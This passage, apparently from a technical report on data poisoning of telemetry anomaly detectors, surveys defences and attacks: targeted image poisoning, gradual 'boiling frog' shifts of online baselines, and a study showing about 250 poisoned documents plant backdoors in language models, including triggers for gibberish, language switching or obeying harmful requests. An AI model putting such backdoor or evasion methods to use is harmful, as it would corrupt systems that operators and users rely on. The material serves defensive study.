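Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to a filter that combined the two centre-based distances and used the true class centres. With ε = 0.3, it guaranteed an error of at most 7% on the MNIST digits and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack they tried raised either error above 4%. But on the IMDB reviews, an attack with ε = 0.03 got past the same filter and raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable, and the two class centres lie close together. A false review can therefore combine thousands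 of small oddities and still look ordinary. Event counts and log text are more like the reviews than the digits, because a large application can write thousands of kinds of message.

The guarantee holds only if the training set is large enough that loss on training data is close to loss on new data, and if discarding the outliers among the genuine records doesn't change the model much. The calculation also requires a convex loss function, which rules out most neural networks. Because the calculation needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to compare filters during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. It does not cover targeted attacks that change a handful of predictions without changing the average loss.

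The filter can also discard many genuine records. Steinhardt and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data in the cases they plotted. A filter this strict discards at least 30% of genuine records, or 294,000 of the 980,000 that honest servers in the fleet send each week.

Most importantly, the poison must not influence the filter. When the defender estimated the class centres from the mixed data, the guarantee held up well for ε up to 0.05. At ε = 0.3, the attacker moved the centres far enough to change which records the filter accepted, and the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. An ε of 0.3 is a ν of 23%, which is unrealistic for the whole fleet but well below the attacker's 40% share of one hardware type. An operator who has a reference set should therefore fit the filter to that set and keep it fixed, at least until the system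 changes.

### When the filter does little better than chance

Raising the error rate on all inputs requires a substantial change to the model, but an attacker who wants only one wrong answer can use records that differ much less from genuine ones. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of attack on image classifiers. The attack alters a small share of the training images so slightly that a person would still give them their existing labels. During training, the altered images together push the network toward misclassifying one chosen picture, which is not in the training data.

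On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, altering 1% of the training images made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

In a separate test, the researchers altered 4% of the training images and applied an outlier filter. The table gives averages over six runs.

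| Share removed | Altered images removed | Expected by chance | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 |

The 10% filter removed 500 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, so the filter must have worked only within the class that contained the poison. The 2,000 altered images made up 40% of that class. The filter removed 248 of them and 252 clean images, leaving 1,752 altered images among 4,500, so the altered share fell only from 40% to 39%.

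However, the number of poisoned images left is an imperfect measure of the remaining danger. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argued in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) that only some of the altered images in such attacks do the damage. As training proceeds, those images start to push the network in directions unusual for their class. Dropping images that did this during training greatly reduced the success of several targeted attacks, including this one. A filter that examines how a record affects training can therefore work when one that examines the record's features fails.

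Adaptive attacks have also improved. Some backdoor filters rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the network's internal representation of the data. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), by Qi, Xie and colleagues, presents attacks that avoid forming such a group. Filters that had worked on earlier backdoors largely failed against them.

Geiping and colleagues found one defence that weakened their attack, a form of differentially private training. It limits the size of each training step and adds random noise, so that no small set of examples can have much effect. Pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew how much noise the defender would add could partly compensate for it.

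Telemetry may give this kind of attacker less room to make subtle changes. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers that can each change a little without anyone noticing, while a disk record might contain a dozen, some of them whole numbers such as error counts. Nobody appears to have measured how much difference this makes. But if the model reads a whole week of a server's metrics at once, the attacker can again adjust thousands of values.

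### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The limits considered so far all depend on the attacker's share of the data. Collecting more genuine records reduces that share, but this seems not to prevent backdoors in language models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

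The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The researchers measured how unpredictable the text became (its perplexity). They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 for every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the largest.

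Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They also found it when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model stayed the same size throughout. Another likely reason is that clean data rarely contain the trigger, so adding more does little to train the model out of the backdoor behavior.

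Unlike a backdoor, an indiscriminate attack has to overcome genuine records that directly contradict it. When Koh and colleagues ran one such attack on the Enron emails, the error reached 13% with 1% poison and 21% with 3%. An operator worried about general accuracy can still consider the percentage of poisoned records, but one worried about a backdoor needs to consider their number.

The table shows how a fixed count of poisoned records affects screening. It assumes that an attacker needs 250 records, and that the screen flags all 250 and has a false alarm rate α of 1%.

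| Training records | Poisoned share | Genuine records flagged | Flagged records per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | About 10,000 | 41 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | About 100,000 | 401 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | About 1,000,000 | 4,001 |

The number of false alarms grows with the data while the amount of poison stays the same. To keep the number of flagged records at about 10,000 as the data grew from one million records to 100 million, the operator would have to cut α from 1% to 0.01%, and this stricter definition of "anomalous" would usually miss more poison.

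The screen must also catch nearly all poisoned records. If the attacker with 40 servers sends 20,000 poisoned records a week, a screen that catches 98% of them still lets 400 through. A cap of 500 records per server doesn't help, since the attacker needs only six or seven records from each captured server to reach 250.

The figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to logs unchanged. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the same amount of text would fill 14,000 log lines of 30 tokens. Souly and colleagues did not test fault predictors or other models trained on tables of numbers. They did not test any screen either, and a text-quality filter would probably have spotted their gibberish easily. They used simple backdoors and did not check whether these would survive the further training that turns a language model into a commercial assistant. In the language-switching experiment,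 continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The general warning that a very small ν is not, by itself, evidence of safety still seems likely to apply.

### Can anyone tell a planted pattern from a natural one?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one, and that detecting backdoors in general is therefore impossible.

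Suppose 300 of the fleet's records contain the event code E417, and all are labeled "healthy". The code may be a real sign of health, because a maintenance program writes it only after a disk passes a thorough test. Or an attacker may have written all 300 records to teach the model that any server reporting E417 is healthy. If the training file is identical in both cases, a program that reads only that file must classify the records the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

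This reasoning is sound, but it covers only detectors that use the training file alone. An operator can check the documentation for what writes E417, or ask a technician to test ten of the disks. If the code appears on 12 servers that share only an administrator's password, a natural explanation becomes less likely, though a rare hardware fault might also affect just 12 servers. Each of these checks uses information from outside the file and relies on its own assumptions, such as that the technician is honest and the documentation is accurate.

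The argument shows that every detector gets some case wrong, but such cases could be rare in practice, so it doesn't show that detectors usually fail. It helps to know what each detector assumes, because an adaptive attacker looks for a way to make that assumption false. Neighbour scores assume that poisoned records lie apart from the rest, and voting among time slices assumes that an attack is short.

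Khaddaj and colleagues then assumed that the planted pattern is the strongest one in the training data, and built a working detector on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable when an attacker needs a backdoor to work nearly every time, but it is less safe for telemetry, where strong natural patterns are common. The difference between two hardware types could easily be stronger than anything an attacker plants, and an operator who removed the strongest pattern would then delete true and useful information.

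### Voting among models trained on separate sources

If the operator has authenticated every record, it already has one kind of outside information, which is the server that sent each record. Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Telemetry is most naturally divided by sender. Voting among the resulting models comes with a guarantee that voting among time slices lacks.

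Suppose the operator trains 51 models and assigns each of the 2,000 servers permanently to one of them, so that each model learns from about 39 servers. For some server, 40 models predict "healthy" and 11 predict "about to fail". A captured server can influence only the model it belongs to. In the worst case, each corrupted model moves one vote from one side to the other and so reduces the margin by two. If 14 models are corrupt, honest training could have given a vote as close as 26 to 25, which is still "healthy". With 15, it could have been 25 to 26. In general, a vote of a to b is safe against

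(a − b − 1) / 2

corrupted models, rounded down, and here this is (40 − 11 − 1) / 2 = 14.

This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. It covers backdoors, records that pass every anomaly score, and attacks that need only 250 records, because one captured server spoils at most one model however many records it sends. It guarantees only that the poison didn't change the prediction, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

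The attacker with 40 servers nevertheless exceeds it. If the operator assigned servers at random, those 40 would belong to about 28 of the 51 models on average, since

51 × (1 − (50/51)⁴⁰) ≈ 28.

Even a unanimous vote of 51 to 0 is safe against only 25 corrupted models, so in a typical case the operator could not use the proof to guarantee any prediction. The attack might still fail, because the captured servers are at most a few of the 39 or so behind most of the affected models and might not change those models' votes.

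Using more models would restore the guarantee. The table gives the smallest winning margin that is safe even if each of the 40 captured servers corrupts a different model.

| Models | Servers per model | Closest safe vote | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 39 | None | – |
| 101 | 20 | 91 to 10 | 90% |
| 201 | 10 | 141 to 60 | 70% |
| 501 | 4 | 291 to 210 | 58% |

The models become less accurate as each one trains on fewer servers, which is particularly serious when the event they predict is rare. Suppose 60 servers failed during the training window. With 51 models, records of those failures would reach about 35 models, a majority. With 501 models, they would reach at most 60, and the other 441 or more would train without any examples of failure. Those models would probably classify every server as healthy and outvote the rest, so the ensemble would keep its guarantee but be useless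 for predicting faults.

Another option is to assign related servers to the same model. All 40 captured servers are of one hardware type, so if the operator had given that type's 100 servers to a single model, the attacker could have corrupted only one vote. But the other 50 models would have learned nothing about that hardware, so their votes on it would mostly be guesses. The operator would do better to group servers by something that affects who can capture them but has little to do with how disks fail, such as which team holds the administrator password.

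The guarantee also requires the models to be completely separate. If the operator scales all the measurements by a fleet-wide average, or first cleans the data with an anomaly detector fitted to every server's records, a captured server can influence all 51 models through that shared step. The operator has to do these steps separately for each model or base them on a fixed reference set.

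## Poisoning spread over many retraining rounds

Nobody can poison a fixed reference set once the operator has chosen it, but the set goes out of date. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed. The system had drifted so far between recordings that a detector trained on the older data could become useless, and the remedy was to retrain it on the newer data.

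Many operators refit the baseline on recent records. This helps an attacker who spreads the poisoning over many retraining rounds. Each false record needs to be only slightly unusual, because the records that pass in one round help define what is normal in the next.

### A baseline that follows the attacker

Suppose a screen accepts disk temperatures within 10 °C of the average of last week's accepted readings. That average is 40 °C, so the screen accepts 30 to 50 °C, and an attacker wants it to accept 65 °C.

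If the attacker wrote every reading, this would take two weeks. Reporting 50 °C throughout the first week would move the average to 50 °C and the upper limit to 60 °C. Reporting 60 °C throughout the second would move the limit to 70 °C. No reading would exceed the limit in force when it arrived.

An attacker who writes only 40% of the readings achieves much less. The other 60% still average 40 °C, so after a week of false readings at 50 °C the average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44 °C. The attacker can then report 54 °C, which raises the average to 45.6 °C, and the week after that it reaches 46.2 °C. The gains keep shrinking, and the average never passes 46.7 °C. The screen would then accept readings up to 56.7 °C, so the attacker can never get a reading of 65 °C accepted.

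In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) derived limits of this kind for records with any number of measurements. Their detector computes the mean of its training records and flags any new record farther than a radius r from it. Only accepted records update the mean, and r stays fixed. The attacker can only append records but, as in other white-box attacks, knows the training data and the current mean.

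Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, which is the distance the mean has moved toward the attacker's target divided by the radius r. In the temperature example, a move from 40 to 46.7 °C is a displacement of 0.67 radii. A target that starts 2.5 radii from the mean, as 65 °C does, is accepted once D reaches 1.5. They prove that the attacker gains most from each record by placing it exactly on the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target.

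### When the attacker writes all the new data

If the detector keeps all its history, starting with n genuine records, each poisoned record counts for less than the one before, because it is averaged with a growing number of others. The first moves the mean by about r/n, but after i poisoned records the next moves it by only about r/(n + i). Adding up these steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

so the attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) records. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number grows exponentially with D.

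A fixed window of n records removes this protection. Every poisoned record moves the mean by r/n, no matter how many came before, and the displacement is simply

D = i/n.

The table compares the two for n = 10,000.

| Displacement in radii | Poisoned records needed with all history kept | Poisoned records needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 190,900 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 1,474,100 | 50,000 |

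If the detector keeps all its history, an attacker needs a very large number of poisoned records to shift it far, but it also can't follow genuine drift. After 190,900 further records, a new one has a weight of only about one in 200,000.

The result D = i/n applies to a simplified window in which each new record replaces an average one. Kloft and Laskov also considered dropping the oldest record, a random one, or the one most similar to the new arrival. In simulations with 100 records, displacement under the last rule still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned records, even though similar false records would mostly replace one another. It grew faster when each record had more measurements, and with enough measurements this rule was less safe than the simplified window.

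They then tried the attack on real web requests, using a window of 250 and the rule that drops the most similar record. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the window, depending on the target. The attack progressed about half as fast as D = i/n predicts, partly because the poisoned records had to be valid requests and so could only approximate the ideal ones.

### When genuine records keep arriving

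An attacker who writes only a share ν of the new records has to work against the rest, which pull the mean back toward its original position. Suppose the operator retrains every week on that week's records alone. If the displacement is D at the start of a week, the attacker's records lie at D + 1 radii and the genuine ones average zero, so the new displacement is ν(D + 1). Starting from zero, the weekly values are ν, then ν + ν², then ν + ν² + ν³, and the series approaches

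ν / (1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement has the same limit when the detector updates after every record. For large windows, chance variation around the expected value becomes negligible. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 and a 5% share, the displacement closely followed the theoretical curve over 500,000 records.

This guarantee is stronger than the one that keeping all the history gives against an attacker who writes every record. There, the shift in the mean grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so enough records will eventually reach any target, while here the limit is ν/(1 − ν) for any number of records. In the fleet of 2,000 servers, the attacker's 2% share can move the mean by at most 0.020 radii on average. If the attacker could raise that share to 20% by sending more records, the limit would be 0.25 radii, which is a good reason to cap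 each sender's contribution. For the hardware type where the attacker writes 40% of the records, the limit is 0.67 radii.

### When the screen starts rejecting genuine records

The limit ν/(1 − ν) applies only while the detector keeps accepting every genuine record. In the temperature example, when the average is 46.7 °C, the detector rejects readings below 36.7 °C. If a tenth of the genuine readings are that cool, the attacker's share of the accepted readings rises from 40% to 43%, and the limit rises from 0.67 to 0.74. The average can then move further and exclude more genuine readings. The remaining genuine readings are warmer, so they also pull the average back less.

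To stop this, Kloft and Laskov have the operator measure the false alarm rate as the detector updates. If it exceeds a chosen α, the operator restores a safe earlier state. The expected displacement then stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For small values this is roughly ν + α, so the false-alarm rate the operator tolerates has much the same effect as an equal increase in the attacker's share. The table uses α = 1%. Its last column applies the looser limit to the temperature screen, which accepted readings up to 50 °C before the attack.

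| Attacker's share | Limit if all genuine records pass, in radii | Limit with α = 1%, in radii | Highest temperature accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.031 | 50.3 °C |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 52.6 °C |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 56.8 °C |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 60.2 °C |

The false alarm check keeps the true limit on the displacement close to ν/(1 − ν) once the detector can reject genuine records, but it doesn't push the displacement below that value. The proof also assumes that genuine records spread symmetrically around the original mean along the attacker's chosen direction, so that resetting the detector doesn't help the attacker. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail for some ways of representing the data, though their results still matched the theory well.

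### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these limits on a sample of 2,950 web requests, drawn from about 145,000 recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. They used 69 attacks from 20 classes of exploit, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an intruder's code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests.

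All 20 classes lay surprisingly close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. To make the detector accept a target at distance D beyond the boundary, the attacker needs a share of at least

ν = D / (1 + D),

which came to between 5.5% and 15.2% for the 20 classes.

They simulated the attack for the nearest and the furthest class. For the furthest, the theoretical minimum was 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, the minimum was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The close match is impressive, but the simulation's conditions favored the theory. In the related test of false alarms, the genuine requests were drawn repeatedly from a fixed set of 500, so normal traffic never drifted.

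The result for the furthest target also shows that a false alarm limit does little against a small displacement. Kloft and Laskov limited false alarms to 0.5% in the simulation they ran to check the theory, and an attacker with 16% of the traffic still succeeded.

If the fleet's records were distributed like these requests, a 2% share would be too small for any of the 20 targets, and a 40% share would be more than enough for all of them. An operator could therefore feel reassured by the fleet-wide figure while the screen for one hardware type was failing.

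### Why other detectors need their own analysis

The limits depend on a clean starting point, a fixed radius, a steady share of records from the attacker, and genuine records whose true average doesn't change. Real telemetry rarely meets the last condition. If a hot summer raises disk temperatures by 3 °C, the detector should follow, and the attacker's displacement adds to that shift. The radius often isn't fixed either, because many operators refit the threshold along with the baseline. Kloft and Laskov kept it fixed partly because updating it would give the attacker another way to poison the detector.

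The limits also depend on averaging, since genuine records restrain the attacker only by pulling the mean back. A detector might instead score a record by the distance to its fifth nearest neighbour. Five false records just inside the threshold would then lead it to accept five more a little further out, and so on. About 15 records could extend the accepted region by three times the threshold distance, provided they all stay in the window. Genuine records elsewhere don't prevent this, so the attacker's share of the data hardly matters.

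*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* therefore derives separate estimates of how many poisoned records an attacker would need against DBSCAN, the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM, and compares them with the numbers needed on standard test datasets. A bound for one detector is a poor guide to the bound for another, even when both perform equally well on clean data.

Voting among models trained on time slices has the same problem. A later version of Cretu and colleagues' method uses existing micro-models to clean the data for the newest one. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows those micro-models can send records that all of them accept. The newest model then learns from the false records and joins the vote.

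### Gradual poisoning of a network traffic detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities and large organisations. The detector raises an alarm when the PCA residual, the part of the current traffic that lies outside the main directions of normal variation, is too large. The attacker wants to hide a later flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a target.

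The attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, to the route the flood will take. If the chaff makes that route variable enough, PCA treats its variation as normal, so the flood leaves only a small residual. The same researchers had found earlier that simply keeping more directions in the model doesn't help.

The attacker can add the chaff within a short period or increase it gradually over several retraining rounds. Researchers call the gradual schedule Boiling Frog, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion paper, reports that the gradual schedule greatly reduced the amount of chaff while lengthening the attack only moderately. The attack is harder to spot by volume because no single week shows a large increase.

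Rubinstein and colleagues tested three poisoning schemes. Moderate amounts of chaff substantially raised the attacker's chance of evading detection and worsened the tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. Moving the detection threshold may not fix the second problem, because any threshold that catches the attack may also flag a great deal of ordinary traffic.

#### How a robust measure of spread helps

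The defence replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics. Suppose that traffic normally varies with a standard deviation of 8 units along one of the main directions, and of only 2 units along the route that the attacker wants to use. The attacker adds 30 units of chaff during 10% of the measurement intervals. The standard deviation along that route rises to

√(2² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 30²) = 9.2,

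so PCA now ranks the route above a genuine main direction. If the detector instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, scaled to match the standard deviation, the figure rises only from 2 to about 2.3 and the ranking doesn't change.

In the tests, poisoning affected the robust detector much less, and the detector kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. It lost little accuracy on clean traffic. Like other robust methods, it still works only if poisoned data is a minority.

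Poisoning barely reduced the performance of the PCA detector that Ozbek and colleagues tested, but their attack records, unlike the chaff, were not designed to change what PCA learns.

### Autoencoders in industrial plants

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports a more encouraging result for industrial plants, finding autoencoders harder to poison gradually than might be expected. The extended study by Kravchik and colleagues is less reassuring. Poisoning succeeded in most of its tests on recorded plant data, and the outcome depended heavily on the detector's settings.

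The attacker in the extended study controls one sensor and has full knowledge of the detector. The attacker might report that a tank is nearly empty while it is filling, so that the control system lets it overflow. The detector is retrained regularly, but only on data that raised no alarm. So the attacker has to move the false readings toward the planned attack in steps small enough to raise no alarm, without causing the retrained detector to raise alarms about normal operation.

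The researchers tried two ways of choosing the steps. One moves the readings part of the way to the target and takes a smaller step whenever the detector flags the change. The other uses the network's gradients to estimate which changes would help most. Both stop after 300 attempts.

The main data came from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. The researchers recreated seven attacks on tank level sensors by altering parts of the plant's normal recordings. The table shows how many of these attacks each method hid. With a longer sequence, the autoencoder reconstructs more consecutive readings at once.

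| Readings in each sequence | Hidden by simple steps | Hidden by gradient-based steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Longer sequences also slowed the successful attacks. With simple steps, the attacker needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples when each sequence had 2 readings, and between 5 and 39 when it had 30. A false value affects every sequence that contains it, so the attacker has to keep more of the signal consistent.

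The alarm threshold also had a large effect. The researchers used 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the other three, on a scale where the normal readings span 1.0. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed and defeated many attempts. On the full SWaT data, they could have set it as low as 0.05 without adding false alarms, so the detectors in the table were looser than necessary. Each detector also modelled only three or four of the 51 signals the plant records. A model covering more signals might have detected that the false level disagreed with other sensors.

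Two further datasets, from a simulated water network and a second small plant, gave similar results. In each, at least one of the two methods hid the attack at every sequence length.

#### How far the attack can go

No limit like ν/(1 − ν) is known for these networks. In tests on artificial wave signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. But with unlimited time, Kravchik and colleagues could make the detector accept any target that its output layer could represent. That layer can only produce values within a fixed range, which gives some protection. Attacks that kept the signal within its normal range could be much larger than those that pushed it outside.

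They argue that in practice genuine drift would undo some of the poisoning during a long attack, which is true of random drift but not of drift in the attacker's direction. They also argue that a human operator would have more time to notice the poisoning, but this requires someone to be looking at the readings, which is more likely in a plant control room than for a fleet of servers.

The attacker also needs to know the detector quite well. When the researchers developed the poison on an autoencoder and applied it to a convolutional network, another common design, the poison failed to hide the attack under all 70 combinations of settings. But the second detector's reconstruction error fell by a similar amount, so more poison might have worked.

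A working plant poses a further difficulty for the attacker because its controllers act on the false readings. The researchers studied this in a simulated chemical plant. When a flow sensor reads too high, for example, a controller closes a valve, the true flow falls and levels elsewhere begin to change. Poisoning can therefore disturb the plant, become easier to notice, or even shut the process down before the planned attack. The attacker does not face this difficulty with telemetry that people only store and analyse, but may face it in a computing system that automatically adds or removes servers according to reported load.

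### What a longer window buys

Doubling the window size n doubles the number of poisoned records needed by an attacker who writes all the new data. A larger window only delays an attacker who writes a limited share, because the limit ν/(1 − ν) doesn't depend on n.

If the attacker has a 20% share and the operator retrains weekly, a one-week window allows a displacement of 0.20 radii after one week and 0.24 after two. A ten-week window allows 0.02 after one week and 0.22 after ten. Both approach 0.25. The longer window helps if somebody is likely to discover the captured servers within those ten weeks, or if the attacker can't keep up the effort.

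The same delay applies to genuine changes. If new cooling equipment lowers every disk temperature by 5 °C overnight, then after a week a one-week average reflects the whole change, while a ten-week average has moved by only 0.5 °C. A sudden drop of 12 °C would put the typical reading at 28 °C, below the screen's lower limit of 30 °C. Since rejected readings don't update the average, the screen might never adapt without help.

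### Holding new data back before training

An operator can also keep all new records out of training for a fixed time, whereas quarantine holds back only flagged records. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data until there is enough to reliably estimate the false alarm rate, for example after 24 hours, and only then using it to update the detector.

A longer delay also gives the operator time to learn about an attack from other evidence. If the fleet's operator holds records for four weeks and discovers the captured servers after three, it can delete everything they sent during the attack before any model has trained on it. If it had released the records immediately, three weekly versions of the model would already have trained on 60,000 false records. But if the attacker stays hidden for a year, a four-week delay only postpones the effect by four weeks.

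This delay keeps the model four weeks behind. That may be acceptable for predicting disk failures, since disks age slowly, but hardly for a spam filter, whose input can change within hours. To reduce the lag, an operator can release records early from sources that outsiders have little chance of controlling and hold back the rest.

### Testing each update on held-out records

Before releasing a retrained detector, the operator can run it on genuine records held out of training and count how many it flags. In Kloft and Laskov's experiments, the false alarm rate was about 0.1% in normal operation, and they judged 0.5% a reasonable limit.

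Their held-out set had 500 requests, which is small for such low rates. At the normal rate of 0.1%, it should produce half a false alarm on average, and the 0.5% limit allows two. If the operator drew a fresh set for each check, the count would exceed the limit by chance about once in 70 checks. With 10,000 held-out records, the normal count would be 10 and the limit 50, and the count would almost never exceed the limit by chance.

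The held-out records have to come from sources the operator trusts. If they come from the ordinary stream, they will include the attacker's records, which are designed to pass the screen. If 40% of the held-out records are false and all of them pass, an actual false alarm rate of 1% would be measured as 0.6%. Servers that technicians have recently inspected would be a better source, as would records from before the attack if the system hasn't changed much since.

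The check detects a moving baseline sooner when the radius fits the genuine data tightly. If genuine temperatures run from 32 to 48 °C and the screen accepts 30 to 50 °C, the average can rise by 2 °C before the coolest genuine readings fall outside the accepted range. If they run only from 37 to 43 °C, it can rise by 7 °C, or 0.7 radii, without a false alarm. However, a tighter radius also makes the detector less tolerant of harmless variation.

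Genuine drift can also raise the false alarm rate, so a failed check is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. Statistical tests for change can help distinguish drift from poisoning.

### Keeping a model to fall back on

When the check fails, the operator needs an earlier version of the detector to return to. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the detector goes back to its original clean state. In an earlier version of their paper (2010), the operator also switches off updates for a time, so the same records can't immediately move the restored detector again.

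Last week's model is usually the easiest to restore, but it may already be poisoned. If the attacker has moved the mean by 0.05 radii a week for ten weeks before the check fails, last week's version is displaced by 0.45 radii. The operator should therefore keep several older versions, including one from a time when there was good reason to trust the data. The operator should also keep the records used to train each version, because retraining on the same poisoned window would bring the problem back.

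Comparing each version only with the one before it is a weak test, because a rule that allows up to 0.1 radii of movement a week permits 5.2 radii in a year. A second limit on the total movement since the trusted version would catch this. Legitimate drift will eventually reach that limit too, and then someone has to examine the system and approve a new starting point.

An attacker might trip the false alarm check on purpose, because a detector that keeps returning to an old state becomes more outdated as the system it monitors changes. The operator could respond by excluding the most suspicious sources and retraining on the rest, so that updates can resume during the investigation.

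## Telling poisoning from genuine change in the system

When a screen flags three times as many records as usual, the operator has to find out whether someone is poisoning the data or the system has changed. Large systems change all the time. Meta (2026) reports that FBDetect, its tool for finding changes that make software slower or more expensive to run, catches thousands of them every week. In the fleet of 2,000 servers, a software release may double the number of log lines, new disks may run 5 °C cooler than the old ones, and load may rise before a holiday. Each of these changes makes many records differ from past data, and the screen flags records that differ.

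Sometimes the measurements change even though the system's overall behavior doesn't. *FBDetect* (2024), a paper on the same tool, found that 34% of the apparent regressions in single functions were false positives caused by engineers moving work from one function to another. FBDetect therefore checks total resource use at a higher level and reports nothing if it has barely changed. A fleet operator can make a similar check when a release renames an error code, because the old code's count drops to zero and the new code's count jumps, but their sum stays the same.

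### Comparing two sets of records

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single measurement. For every possible value, it compares the share of records at or below that value in each set, and its statistic D is the largest gap. With n independent records in each set, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about

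1.36 × √(2/n).

Suppose an attacker writes a fraction ν of the new records and the others haven't changed. Apart from sampling noise, D can't exceed ν, however extreme the false values are. An attacker who writes 2% of the records can therefore raise D to at most 0.02. With 500 records in each set, the alarm level is 0.086, so the test would almost certainly miss the attack. With a million in each set, the alarm level is 0.0019, so the test could detect it.

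The test would also flag changes caused by warm weather. If a warm week raises every disk temperature by a tenth of a standard deviation, D is about 0.04, twice the largest D the attacker could cause.

The KS test also misses changes in how measurements move together, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, point out. If hot servers used to be busy and are now idle, the separate distributions of load and temperature may be exactly as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole records. It takes the average similarity of pairs within each set and subtracts the similarity of pairs across the sets:

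MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y),

where k is a measure of similarity, x and x′ are records from the first set, and y and y′ are from the second. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online retail, ran a version of MMD at production scale. For strong drift, and with a threshold calibrated on data without drift, it detected 80.4% of the changes at a false positive rate of 3.2%.

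MMD did much worse in a smaller experiment. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared daily batches from a table of personal incomes with a fixed reference over 30 simulated days. MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift in people's ages, while the KS test detected the largest shift, of 20 years, on up to 90% of days. The population stability index, an industry measure that compares histograms, raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200.

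False alarms also accumulate across tests. An operator who tests ten metrics on each of 2,000 servers at the 1% significance level every week can expect 200 false alarms each time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes each test much less sensitive. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the appendix lists identical counts with and without it. The counts are all well below the 1.5 false alarms that a single uncorrected daily test at the 5% level should produce in 30 days, so the software may have corrected the threshold in both cases.

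Even a well-calibrated test detects only that the distribution has changed. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, observes that most definitions of drift also don't distinguish which part of the process generating the data has changed. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream*, conclude that existing detectors can't tell real drift from drift that an attacker has staged. They describe how an attacker can exploit this by faking a change so that the model adapts to false data, or by contradicting a real change so that the model adapts too late.

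### Adding up small shifts

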